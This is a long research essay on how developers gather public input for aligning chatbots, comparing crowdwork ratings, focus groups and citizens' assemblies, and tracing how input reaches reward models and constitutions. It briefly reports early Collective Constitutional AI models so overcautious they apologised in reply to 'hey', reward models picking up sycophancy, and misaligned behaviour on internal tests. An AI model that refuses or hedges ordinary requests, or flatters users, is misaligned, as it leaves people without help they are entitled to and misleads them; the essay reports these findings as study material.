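False claims of belonging to a group do the most harm when the group is a small share of the platform. Suppose 2% of a platform's workers belong to the group a developer wants to study, and 2% of the rest falsely claim to. Among 1,000 workers, 20 belong to the group and about 20 others say they do, so about half of the sample is impostors. If the group made up half of the platform, the same rate of lying would produce only about 2% impostors. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about group membership before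 revealing whom they are looking for, and by including a question about something that doesn't exist to catch people who say yes to everything.

A survey shared through an open link has even less protection than one run on a platform. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey advertised through professional and social networks that received 32 responses in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

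### What identity checks, video and physical presence verify

A platform's identity check links an account to a real person's document. Bradley (2026), in *The AI agent debate in online research*, says Prolific, the company he heads, uses "bank-grade ID verification" and more than 50 other screening checks. Such checks make it harder to open accounts in bulk. But the accounts AlgorithmWatch investigated relied on genuine documents, so a check at registration cannot show who later completes a task.

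| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document at registration | A real person's document backs the account | Who does the work, and whether they use AI |
| Monitoring during the task | Whether software seems to operate the browser, or text arrives by pasting | Advice from a chatbot on another device |
| Live video | A person is present and can hold a conversation | What is on their screen; their identity, unless someone compares their face with a document |
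| Physical presence | The person in the room gives the answers, and staff can see whether they use a phone | Whether what they say about themselves is true |

These checks don't confirm most of the characteristics that purposive sampling relies on. An identity document may show age and nationality, but not whether someone is gay, has a chronic illness or grew up in a particular community. A person can lie about these things to a recruiter on the phone as easily as on a web form. Discussion makes the lie harder to keep up, because a moderator can ask follow-up questions and other members may notice that a story doesn't fit. But this can also cast suspicion on genuine members whose experience is unusual.

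Focus groups are also vulnerable to AI use. Xu and Malkin cite Stafford and colleagues, who flagged about 21% of focus group participants as possible AI users because of the similarity of their text. Even in a live session, people may bring answers that a chatbot helped them prepare. Researchers who collect written reasons online before a discussion cannot be sure who wrote them.

A single impostor also matters more in a small group than among 1,500 crowdworkers, where one false respondent hardly affects the average. In a study like Bergman's, where a single objection could become a rule, an impostor could add a rule in a community's name and influence what the other participants say.

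For most rating tasks on a well-run platform, the evidence does not justify bringing people into a room just to prove they are human. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI help. Even attentive people may give inconsistent answers. A cheaper precaution would be to invite a random sample of raters to a short video call, as Litman's team did with suspicious accounts, and ask them to rate a few new answers and explain their choices.

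## Who is recruited, who is left out and who speaks

Identity checks can keep impostors out of a study, but they don't bring in people who never heard of it or could not take part. Studies lose people at several stages. Organisers can reach only part of a population and invite only some of the people they can reach. Many invitees decline, others accept but don't turn up, and some who attend hardly get to speak.

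Mira is a hypothetical warehouse worker whose shifts change. She belongs to an ethnic minority that makes up 2% of her country's population, and her only internet connection is a phone with a small data allowance. A developer wants to know how a chatbot should talk about people like her.

### Reaching people and getting them to come

An online platform can offer Mira a task only if she has already joined it. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, point out that unequal access to digital technology strongly affects crowdsourced samples and may exclude some groups. The large preference datasets also have gaps in who they cover. PRISM ran only in English and recruited from a pool concentrated in Europe and North America, while Community Alignment missed several of its demographic targets.

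The organisers of a citizens' assembly can reach Mira by post. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lottery usually begins with invitations to between 10,000 and 30,000 randomly chosen people. But the address list has gaps too. According to Spada and Peixoto, even electoral registers may omit immigrants, homeless people, residents of informal settlements and people who don't vote.

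Focus-group recruiters have the most freedom. They could visit Mira's warehouse or ask a community organisation to introduce them, but few AI projects seem to make this effort. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research articles about AI projects that had involved the public or users. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of them, and only six projects built relationships with communities that then helped to choose. One researcher told the reviewers that the team had started with "the people we could easily contact", although the system was supposed to benefit people the team had left out.

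Most people invited to an assembly decline. In an OECD database, the median acceptance rate is 4%, and nine in ten assemblies with a recorded rate are below 11%. About half the records lack a rate, and organisers do not all count acceptances the same way. For the 2017 British assembly on Brexit, recruiters contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the draw. The acceptance rate could be 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted as accepting.

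A low acceptance rate does no harm if people decline for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Spada and Peixoto doubt that this is usually the case. They cite Jacquet (2017), one of the few studies to ask people why they refused. The reasons included scheduling conflicts, a dislike of public meetings, alienation from politics, and a belief that the assembly would have no impact. Mira might decline because of her shifts, and a colleague because he distrusts technology companies. A developer would particularly want to hear from that colleague. A quota for warehouse workers would not solve this, since the recruiter could fill it with workers who trust such companies.

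Crowdwork is easier to fit around a job like Mira's. She could do even a long task such as PRISM's after a night shift, while a focus group meets at a fixed time. But a study might fill up while she is at work, and her connection might drop halfway through the task. An in-person group wouldn't depend on her connection, but she would have to travel. A video group is probably the worst option for her, because it requires both a free evening and a reliable connection.

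Some people accept an invitation and then don't attend. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that dropout was higher among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people with less permanent housing. The researchers think the likely causes are events such as illness, childcare falling through, transport problems and last-minute work commitments, which people with less money find harder to cope with.

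Organisers often keep alternates on standby, but they must choose them before they know who will drop out. Assos and colleagues propose a method that estimates each member's probability of dropping out from past assemblies, simulates many possible sets of dropouts, and picks the alternates who would best restore the demographic balance. In tests on data from real assemblies, it produced more representative panels than the usual methods and needed fewer alternates. The method assumes that members drop out independently, which is reasonable for strangers. But if a recruiter found a whole focus group at Mira's warehouse, one change to the rota could make half of it drop out.

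Kyi and colleagues suggest paying for travel, childcare and time off work, and letting people take part remotely with live translation. These measures address Mira's practical problems, but they may not be enough. Spada and Peixoto say nobody knows how far larger payments would raise acceptance, or what new biases they would introduce. Even compulsory jury service in the United States often produces panels with too many white, older and better-educated people.

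Moderate losses at each step compound into a large one. Suppose an invitation list covers 80% of Mira's minority and 95% of everyone else. Of those invited, 2% of the minority and 4% of the others accept. Of those selected, 70% of the minority and 90% of the others turn up. If the organisers set no quota for the minority, its share falls from 2% of the population to about 0.7% of the participants.

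### What 2% means in a sample

A random sample of 1,500 people would include about 30 from Mira's minority, though chance could put the number anywhere from about 19 to 41. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, as assumed earlier, the average of 30 ratings has a margin of error of about 9 points. If the group had the losses just described, only about 10 members would remain, and the margin would be about 15 points.

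Smaller samples may well have nobody from the group:

| Sample | People | Expected members of a 2% minority | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two focus groups, random selection | 12 | 0.2 | 78% |
| Assembly of the median size in the OECD's database | 40 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Larger assembly | 100 | 2 | 13% |
| Crowdwork study | 1,500 | 30 | Practically zero |
| Two focus groups, purposive selection | 12 | 12 | Zero |

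Purposive sampling can fill a whole group with people from the minority. If the minority is 2% of the population, a recruiter contacting people at random would need to reach 600 people to find 12 members if everyone agreed to take part, or 15,000 if only 4% did. In practice, recruiters avoid this effort by going through community organisations or personal contacts. The group then consists of people who have such contacts, which may exclude Mira if she never has time to go to a community centre.

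Crowdwork platforms can also use purposive sampling, by offering a task only to workers who say they belong to the minority. This could produce far more than 30 ratings if enough of its members have joined the platform. However, false claims of membership distort results most in samples of small groups.

Once a developer has recruited a minority in this way, it cannot simply combine the answers with everyone else's. Suppose the minority gives an answer an average rating of 30 and the rest of the population gives it 60. The population's average is 59.4. If a study recruited equal numbers from four communities, as *STELA* may have come close to doing, and the minority was one of them, the combined average would be 52.5. The developer can correct the average rating by giving each minority member less weight. Spada and Peixoto note that how to correct a group's decision is much less clear, because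 participants expect their votes to count equally.

In the same example, a representative sample may do little to help Mira. Leaving out her minority would only raise the average from 59.4 to 60. Even if all 30 members in a sample of 1,500 changed their ratings from 100 to 0, the average would fall by just 2 points. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot treats the minority badly has to look at the minority's ratings separately.

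A sample must be large to cover every combination of several characteristics. Spada and Peixoto imagine a population divided equally into five age groups, five income groups, five education levels, five regions and two genders. A sample needs at least 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 people to include one from every combination. If ethnicity replaces one of the five-way divisions, and one ethnic minority makes up 10% of the population, the minimum rises to 2,500. By the same method, a 2% minority would require 12,500. Even then, one person per combination would not represent the others who share it.

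### Who decides which identities count

The Conversation's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* explains that an assembly can mirror the population on only a few characteristics, so its organisers must choose which. Spada and Peixoto report that sampling organisations often advise clients with small samples to set strict targets for two or three characteristics, such as age, education and gender, and to balance others only loosely. If ethnicity is not one of the strict targets, Mira's minority has no guaranteed place. If it is, the organisers may still group several small minorities in a category such as "other".

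Focus group recruiters make similar choices. *STELA*'s "Southeast Asian" category could include a Buddhist from a Thai family and a Muslim from an Indonesian one, who might object to different remarks. A narrower category would solve this problem but leave fewer people to recruit. Mira might think that her shifts affect what she needs from a chatbot more than her ethnicity does, but she has no say in which characteristic the recruiter uses.

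A few well-chosen members cannot speak for a whole community, because nobody elected them and other members may disagree with them. Ali and colleagues found only limited agreement about toxicity among people of the same gender, political leaning or ethnicity.

Spada and Peixoto suggest that organisers stop claiming to represent everyone and instead aim to correct a specific exclusion. This is a better justification for community focus groups than representativeness. A developer could say that its crowdworkers included too few people from the minority to reveal the minority's objections, and that it held two focus groups to find out what it had missed. The developer would still need to show that the minority was underrepresented and explain how it chose the 12 people.

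### How much people speak

The best evidence on unequal speaking comes from an experiment on gender. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, studied 470 people in 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned each group zero to five women and had it decide by either majority vote or unanimity. The groups discussed how to redistribute money that their members would earn later in the session. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track and measured how long they spoke.

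With equal participation, everyone would have 20% of the speaking time. The actual averages in mixed groups were:

| Women in the group | Each woman, majority rule | Each man, majority rule | Each woman, unanimity | Each man, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

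In a discussion of average length, about 25 minutes, a lone woman under majority rule would speak for just over three minutes and each man for about five and a half. Under unanimity, the gap between a lone woman and the men was small and not statistically significant. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that when a group needs everyone's agreement, its members expect to hear from everyone. But unanimity also helped men who were in the minority. A lone man among four women took almost 29% of the speaking time.

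Adding women to a group does not always make participation more equal. Under majority rule, women participated equally only in groups with four women, and under unanimity the participation gap grew as the number of women rose. Each combination of decision rule and number of women included only six to ten mixed groups, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

Participants who spoke more were also more likely to receive votes as the group's most influential member. Well-informed people may both talk more and persuade more, so this does not prove that speaking creates influence. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that under majority rule, women who were outnumbered faced more negative than positive interruptions, and that both they and others then saw them as less influential. Positive interruptions outnumbered negative ones when women were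 numerous or the group had to be unanimous.

The researchers recruited only white participants, so the experiment cannot show what would happen to Mira as a member of an ethnic minority. It also had no active moderator. Many focus groups about chatbots, including Bergman's, do not make a joint decision, so neither decision rule applies to them. Soni and colleagues asked for a shared list of qualities, which is closer to unanimity.

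Deliberative polls provide more reassuring evidence. *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) analysed 99 small groups with 1,474 participants in five American polls, four of which were held online by voice. Men and women did not differ significantly in speaking time, number of words or number of statements. People with higher incomes spoke for longer and used more words, but spoke less often. In the poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes, compared with 13 for white participants. Groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons for their views, contrary to what critics of deliberation would predict.

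Luskin and colleagues examined influence instead of speaking time. They used data from 21 deliberative polls, in which 372 groups discussed a total of 139 issues. If advantage made no difference, a group's average opinion should move towards the initial view of its more advantaged members about half the time. It did so in 44.7% to 48.5% of cases, depending on whether advantage meant being male, being better educated, having a higher income, or all three. The average movement in either direction was at most 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

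Siu worked at the Stanford centre that runs these polls, and Fishkin co-wrote the analysis by Luskin and colleagues, so independent studies would be useful. But the samples are large, and the results are evidence against the view that discussion always favours privileged people.

The polls differ from the experiment in ways that could explain the results. They had moderators, balanced briefings and time with experts, and they didn't ask groups to reach a decision. The online polls also used software that put speakers in a queue. Since none of these studies randomly varied the moderation, they can't show which feature matters most. A developer should not assume that a 90-minute focus group with few of these features will be equally fair.

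Luskin's measure would also be unlikely to detect Mira's exclusion. Groups in those polls averaged about 15 members, so a group would usually include at most one person from a 2% minority. One person can hardly move a group's average, whether or not the others listen, so the change in average opinion will not reveal that she never mentioned a problem because someone interrupted her. Focus-group researchers could measure speaking time from separate recordings, as Karpowitz and colleagues did, and report it alongside their rules.

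### Discussion among members of one group

Mira might speak more freely in a group of only people from her minority. Karpowitz and colleagues found that the average woman spoke for longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups with a female majority. Men gained no significant benefit from all-male groups. People who don't have to defend their experience to outsiders can use their speaking time to describe it in detail, though speaking for longer does not necessarily mean giving better reasons.

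Kyi and colleagues make a political case for separate groups. They propose assemblies that would decide on people's behalf whether companies may collect their data, and suggest that historically marginalised groups may need to make their own decisions because they face different risks. Something similar could apply to chatbots. Mira's minority might want a chatbot to avoid guessing a user's ethnicity, while most of the population may not care because such guesses rarely harm them.

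The main objection, from Sunstein, is that like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk only to each other. The average across all of Luskin's groups moved slightly towards the middle of the scale, but those groups were mixed, so this result is little evidence against the objection. A separate group also has its own inequalities. Mira could be the only woman, or the only person without a degree, in a group recruited for its shared ethnicity. A developer could hold a group just for women or shift workers within the minority, but this would make recruitment even harder.

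### Consultation without power

Even if Mira takes part and everyone listens, she has no control over what the developer does next. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which organisations present exploitative or superficial involvement as democratic. They say that crowdworkers participate through work when they label data, often without recognition. In consultation, designers ask people for their views during short projects. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives one-off focus groups as an example. Sloane and colleagues contrast both forms with participation as justice, which requires a long-term partnership that also benefits the community.

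The review by Delgado and colleagues suggests that such partnerships are rare. Of the 80 projects, 68 asked people about their preferences or values, and 57 of those did so only once. Eight projects let participants help shape the purpose of the system, and eight let them influence the model itself, for example its objectives or the features it used. None let participants rule out using AI, partly because the reviewers searched only for AI projects.

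In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) apply this criticism to preference data. They class *STELA*, PRISM and *Collective Constitutional AI* as consultation, because participants provide input but have no power over the final model. They note that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. Drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, they argue that companies that control language models also control what knowledge the models spread, which strengthens the companies' position. More diverse data may improve the models without changing who controls them.

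Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) similarly argue in *Desired behaviors* that developers turn the political question of who may decide how AI should behave into a technical question of how to fit a model to values. A critic could accept every result about sampling error and speaking time and still object that the company chose the question. In *STELA*, for example, participants could say what was wrong with a chatbot's remark about immigrants but could not decide whether the company should release the chatbot.

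Peter and Devlin describe how a community might have more power. It would train a small language model add-on that controls how video game characters from that community speak, then license it to game studios, and could withdraw permission if it disliked a storyline. This would give Mira's minority a veto, but only if it had the money and technical skill to build the add-on. The proposal also has no obvious equivalent for a general chatbot, which has to answer everyone.

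### Working conditions and guessing what the client wants

Crowdworkers have another reason not to say what they think, because their income may depend on the client's approval. Peter and Devlin summarise several studies of data annotation, the wider industry that includes preference rating. Companies often outsource this work to marginalised groups under poor conditions. Heavy workloads and strict quality requirements can lead to unpaid overtime for workers who fall short. As a result, annotators tend to put what they believe the client expects ahead of their own views.

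This could defeat the purpose of recruiting Mira. Suppose she and the other 29 members of her minority in a sample think an answer deserves 30 points, but rate it 55 because they believe the client finds it acceptable. If everyone else gives it 60, the developer will see a gap of 5 points instead of 30 and conclude that the minority hardly differs. A larger or more diverse sample would not correct the error. Telling workers to rely solely on their own opinion, as Community Alignment did, may not help if they worry that they could lose the job for giving an unusual rating.

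The studies Peter and Devlin cite cover many kinds of annotation, and conditions on a research platform may be much better than at an outsourcing company. Focus-group members can also try to please the organiser, especially when a moderator is watching. But they usually don't depend on the next session for their income, and they can explain an objection that a client might mistake for a careless rating. Peter and Devlin describe *STELA*'s participants as apparently well paid, with room for debate and self-expression.

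Sloane and colleagues recommend treating participation as work, which means asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying them fairly. Developers could also publish raters' working conditions, including how raters could lose pay or access to tasks. To check whether raters are guessing what the client wants, developers could ask some of them for both their own rating and the one they think the client wants, and assure them that neither affects their pay.

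### In defence of limited consultation

Several researchers interviewed by Delgado and colleagues defended modest forms of participation. One admitted that participation in practice often meant two hours of someone's time but argued that this was "better than nothing". The same researcher added that participants who had to make every decision would not "have a life to live". Mira, for example, may be glad to spend an evening explaining what is wrong with a chatbot but not want to join a committee for a year.

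Critics of consultation concede part of this. Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should hand ownership to participants. Peter and Devlin say PRISM provides important evidence about conflicting preferences, and that no form of participation is best everywhere. They favour some central oversight for a chatbot that advises voters, because models run by separate political parties could isolate voters from opposing views. *The Right to AI* (2025) accepts that technical oversight and legal accountability may limit participation in fields such as healthcare. For example, a developer would be right to refuse if a community wanted a chatbot to recommend a dangerous treatment.

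But the "better than nothing" defence assumes that consultation does no harm. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that public agencies have become good at documenting what communities say without letting it constrain them. A developer could likewise use a focus group to claim public support for a decision it had already made. Mira would then have been better off staying at home, since her attendance would lend credibility to a decision she opposed. The defence is much stronger when the developer has not yet decided, tells participants which decisions they can influence, and reports back on what it did with their objections.

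*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that residents have power over the objectives and acceptable risks of AI systems in public spaces, while experts choose the technical means. This answers the objection that ordinary people lack the expertise to govern AI. Selection remains a problem, because organised interests can capture a participatory body and local discussions can reproduce exclusion. If a developer gave Mira's minority a veto over how a chatbot describes it, the people with time to attend the meetings would exercise that veto, and Mira might be unable to attend because of work.

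## What each method costs and how its results reach a model

Paying for travel, childcare and lost wages might bring more people like Mira into a focus group, but it would also raise the already high cost per person. Published pay rates give a rough idea of that cost.

### What a judgement costs

Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so their 1,500 participants earned about £15,750 in total. Bergman and colleagues paid 44 people $150 each for two hours. For the table, we assume that each of the 44 rated eight conversations twice, and we convert pounds at $1.25, roughly the rate when Kirk's team collected its data.

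| | PRISM | *STELA* |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | £9 (about $11) | $75 |
| Total pay | £15,750 (about $19,700) | $6,600 |
| Judgements | 68,371 scores | About 700 ratings |
| Pay per judgement | £0.23 (about $0.29) | About $9 |

In pay alone, a focus-group rating cost about 33 times as much as a crowdworker's score, because focus-group members earned nearly seven times as much per hour and gave about a fifth as many ratings. They gave eight ratings an hour, compared with crowdworkers' 39 scores, because they spent most of the session talking.

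Neither total includes every expense. Kirk's team also had platform fees and needed access to 21 models. Bergman's team hired a recruitment firm, a professional moderator and four specialists for each community. If those 16 specialists had charged $500 each, their fees would have exceeded the payments to all the participants. Rupert's video groups cost $2,750 each on average. At that rate, *STELA*'s eight groups would have cost $22,000, or about $31 per rating.

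An in-person assembly would cost far more. FHI 360 estimated $800 per traveller for a flight, a hotel night and meals. If all 40 members came from far away, travel to a single weekend would cost $32,000, and paying them for 12 hours at *STELA*'s hourly rate would add $36,000. That is $1,700 per member before the organisers pay for a venue, moderators or experts. This estimate combines prices from two studies, and an assembly that drew its members from one city would avoid most of the travel costs.

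Cost per rating is a poor guide to choosing between the methods, because the two sets of ratings have different uses. PRISM's participants scored several answers to each message, which gives up to about 67,000 comparisons that a developer could use to train a reward model. Bergman's participants saw only one version of each conversation, so their 700 ratings contain no comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The $6,600 in participants' pay helped produce 38 rules, at about $174 each, and the reasons behind them. If a language model applied one of these rules to 10,000 pairs of answers, that pay would come to less than two cents per pair, but a badly worded rule would affect all 10,000 pairs.

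Crowdworkers can also supply reasons cheaply. The comments that PRISM's participants wrote about their conversations averaged 29 words each and totaled about 230,000 words. That is roughly twice what people could say in eight 90-minute discussions, but nobody could reply to a comment or ask what it meant.

### From ratings to a reward model

Most of a rater's reasoning is lost at the first step, when the rater clicks on an answer. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase this in English. A longer answer asks what the two unfamiliar words mean. The rater slightly preferred the longer one, and a reward model trained on many such choices might learn to favour length. But the rater's written explanation was that the shorter answer's tone seemed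 snarky and dismissive.

Training then hides how strongly people felt and where they disagreed. The reward model also has to score answers that nobody has rated, and it may rely on accidental patterns in the data to do so. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models can pick up labelling errors and unintended biases, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

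ARGO uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable list of criteria. A developer could learn from the list that the reward model gives long answers higher scores, but not that the raters had cared about tone, because that information never reached the reward model.

### From public statements to a constitution

Written rules keep some of the content of people's reasons, whether the rules guide human raters, as in Chen and Zhang's experiment, or are used to train a model. Bergman's team produced rules but did not train a model on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* followed public input through to a trained model, so readers can see what was lost.

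Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited 1,002 US adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but screening questions excluded anyone who had not recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family. The organizers screened people this way because participants in an unscreened pilot had submitted confused statements.

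Participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Unlike participants in *CoVal*, they saw one another's ideas, but they responded by voting or adding statements, not by discussing reasons with a group. The process was closer to a survey in which respondents help write the questions, although the organisers call it deliberation.

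| Stage | What remained | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1,127 statements | Views of people unfamiliar with AI |
| Moderation | 275 statements | Duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and requests that a constitution could not fulfil |
| Consensus filter | Statements containing 95 distinct ideas | Ideas that either opinion group disliked |
| Merging and rewording | Principles in the form "Choose the response that…" | Original wording, and how often people had raised an idea |
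| Adoption in Claude 3 | One principle | Everything else |

The consensus filter used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns and multiplied the levels of agreement:

Group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The cutoff was 0.723. A statement supported by 100% of one group and 73% of the other would score 0.73 and pass, while one supported by 84% of both would score about 0.71 and fail. The bridging score described earlier would rank the second statement higher because it counts only the least supportive group. Neither measure protects a small minority whose members are scattered across larger opinion groups. In a national sample with only two groups, Mira's 2% would have almost no influence on the result.

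The researchers chose the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own, since they did not know whether training would work with a very different document. They did not base the cutoff on any view about how much support a rule needs.

The filter also removed the hardest choices. It rejected a statement that put the common good above individual preferences and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the opinion groups disagreed about both. The researchers acknowledge that they left trade-offs between the remaining principles to the model.

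The researchers also made choices during training that the public did not. In Constitutional AI, a principle can affect the model only if it applies to some prompt, and the researchers used Anthropic's existing prompts for both constitutions. In its account of *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake", because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. Early versions of the models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. The researchers fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data, so they, rather than the participants, set much of the balance between caution and usefulness.

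### What the public constitution changed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one emphasized impartiality and accessibility more, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

The clearest benefit was the reduction in social bias mentioned earlier. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On questions from American opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which would fit the public's request for impartiality.

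People who talked to both models found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution had a small advantage of 22 Elo points, meaning people would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons. The paper describes this difference as barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's own account reports no significant difference. The paper's text also calls the score "harmlessness" while its table of scores calls it "harmfulness", so the result is ambiguous.

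The public also had little influence on Anthropic's products. According to *The Claude 3 Model Family*, in 2024 Anthropic added one principle to Claude's constitution, telling the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. It had published most of the other principles in May 2023. Anthropic credits the new principle with reducing stereotype bias.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. It sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but its announcement mentions no public vote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that such a thorough document appears to settle questions that should stay open to public debate, and that it leaves the decisions to Anthropic. The company replies in part by publishing the full text, which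 makes the rules easier to criticise but gives critics no power to change them.

Anthropic still consults groups, and its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes dialogues with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, participants kept returning to the idea that a mentor can act as an external conscience. Researchers then gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. They have not yet separated the effect of the reminder from that of pausing to reflect. A discussion can evidently influence a model without producing a rating or a rule, although these participants were specialists and not a cross-section of users.

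### Rules from rankings and written reasons

OpenAI's collective alignment project began with judgements of particular answers instead of general statements. To find out where its roughly 1,000 participants disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

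The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches participants' preferences. The ranker had already been trained on human preference data, so it might have agreed with participants even where the Spec gave little guidance. OpenAI acknowledges the influence of this training and that another model might interpret the Spec differently.

The project turned disagreements into rules in two ways. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and tested which of them brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher cannot read every response with many more participants.

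Staff then reviewed the proposals alongside safety policy, product plans and risks that would not show up in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. They adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

In *CoVal*, a shortened set of criteria predicted preferences as well as the full set. After cleaning, the full dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and used both to score new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ordering in about 75% of comparisons.

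But prediction is only one test of a summary. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to include relevant Islamic context and another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version omits both criteria, so a developer who read only that version would not know about the disagreement.

Bell and colleagues tried to keep more of people's reasoning by starting from raters' explanations of their choices in a dataset called HelpSteer2 and from the instructions for AI that PRISM's participants had written. A language model rewrote each text as one or more principles. Software grouped similar principles, and the model summarised the most central ones in each group. The final constitution took five principles from each source.

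For comparison, the researchers generated a second constitution from the HelpSteer2 choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both, 40 thought the first was better for governing AI in the United States, 10 preferred the second, and one had no preference. This does not show that the explanations helped, because the first constitution also drew on PRISM, whose participants wrote much more about fairness and safety. Those were among the subjects people mentioned when they explained their preference. A constitution made from HelpSteer2 choices and explanations, without PRISM, would have been a fairer test.

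Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no clear preference for either set. The clearest difference, on fairness, favoured the principles from choices alone. People may judge a constitution mainly by whether it covers what matters to them, and rating principles one at a time does not measure that.

Models trained on the two constitutions scored nearly the same on knowledge and bias. But when the models were given 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the first model's answers and 37% of the second's. The size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers coded the answers themselves and only one model was trained on each constitution.

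Other projects have let people build on each other's views without meeting. *OpenAI x DFT* describes an OpenAI-funded trial in which 500 Americans considered questions such as how a chatbot should answer a request for abortion advice. The organisers compiled what they saw as the wisest intuitions into a "moral graph" for training models. In CIP's *Community Models*, a rule needs support only from the opinion groups within one community, not from the whole country.

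### Whether deliberated input makes a better model

None of these projects tests whether a model trained on input from group deliberation serves people better than one trained on ratings people gave alone. *Collective Constitutional AI* compared the public's rules with a developer's, and Bell and colleagues compared two ways of processing what people had written alone. OpenAI compared participants' rankings with its existing rules.

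In a direct test, researchers would recruit people from one pool and randomly assign them either to discuss a set of AI answers or to study the same answers alone for the same length of time. They would derive rules from both groups by the same procedure, train several models on each group's rules, and have new users compare the models without knowing which was which.

The test would need many comparisons because changing a constitution seems to have small effects. With 500 independent comparisons per pair of models, the number in *Collective Constitutional AI*, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of about 56% to 44%. They would need about 2,200 to have the same chance of detecting a preference of 53% to 47%.

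Researchers would also have to decide what it means to serve people better. If users choose the answer they like on first reading, the test favours models trained on raw preferences, because those models learned to predict such choices. A model trained on deliberated rules might do better if users knew more about the subject, or if researchers asked them a week later whether the advice had been useful. Both measures matter, and they could favour different models.

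A second comparison could train one model on ratings people gave alone and another on rules people had discussed. This is closer to the choice developers face, but the results would be harder to interpret because the models would differ in training method as well as in whether people had talked to each other.

### How far AI feedback has replaced people

Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. But in March, Sodhi and colleagues described reward models trained on millions of human preference judgements as the predominant mechanism in RLHF. Neither account gives the share of feedback that comes from people.

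In 2024, Anthropic said that it paid workers through data-work platforms to choose between model outputs, score them and try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Most of this work was used for safety research, and some of it for training.

If a model makes the comparisons, as in AI feedback, the low price of crowdworkers' judgements matters less and the quality of the rules the model applies matters more. That favours spending money on discussion, provided the discussion improves the rules.

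However, a model that applies a rule also has to interpret it. "Choose the response that is most respectful" does not specify whether it is more respectful to correct a user's mistake or to let it pass. The model will decide based on what it has learned elsewhere, which may include the secular leanings that Zhang and colleagues found in most models. So developers still need human ratings to check whether the model applies a rule as people intended. The researchers who trained the over-apologetic models, for example, used human evaluations to correct the balance.

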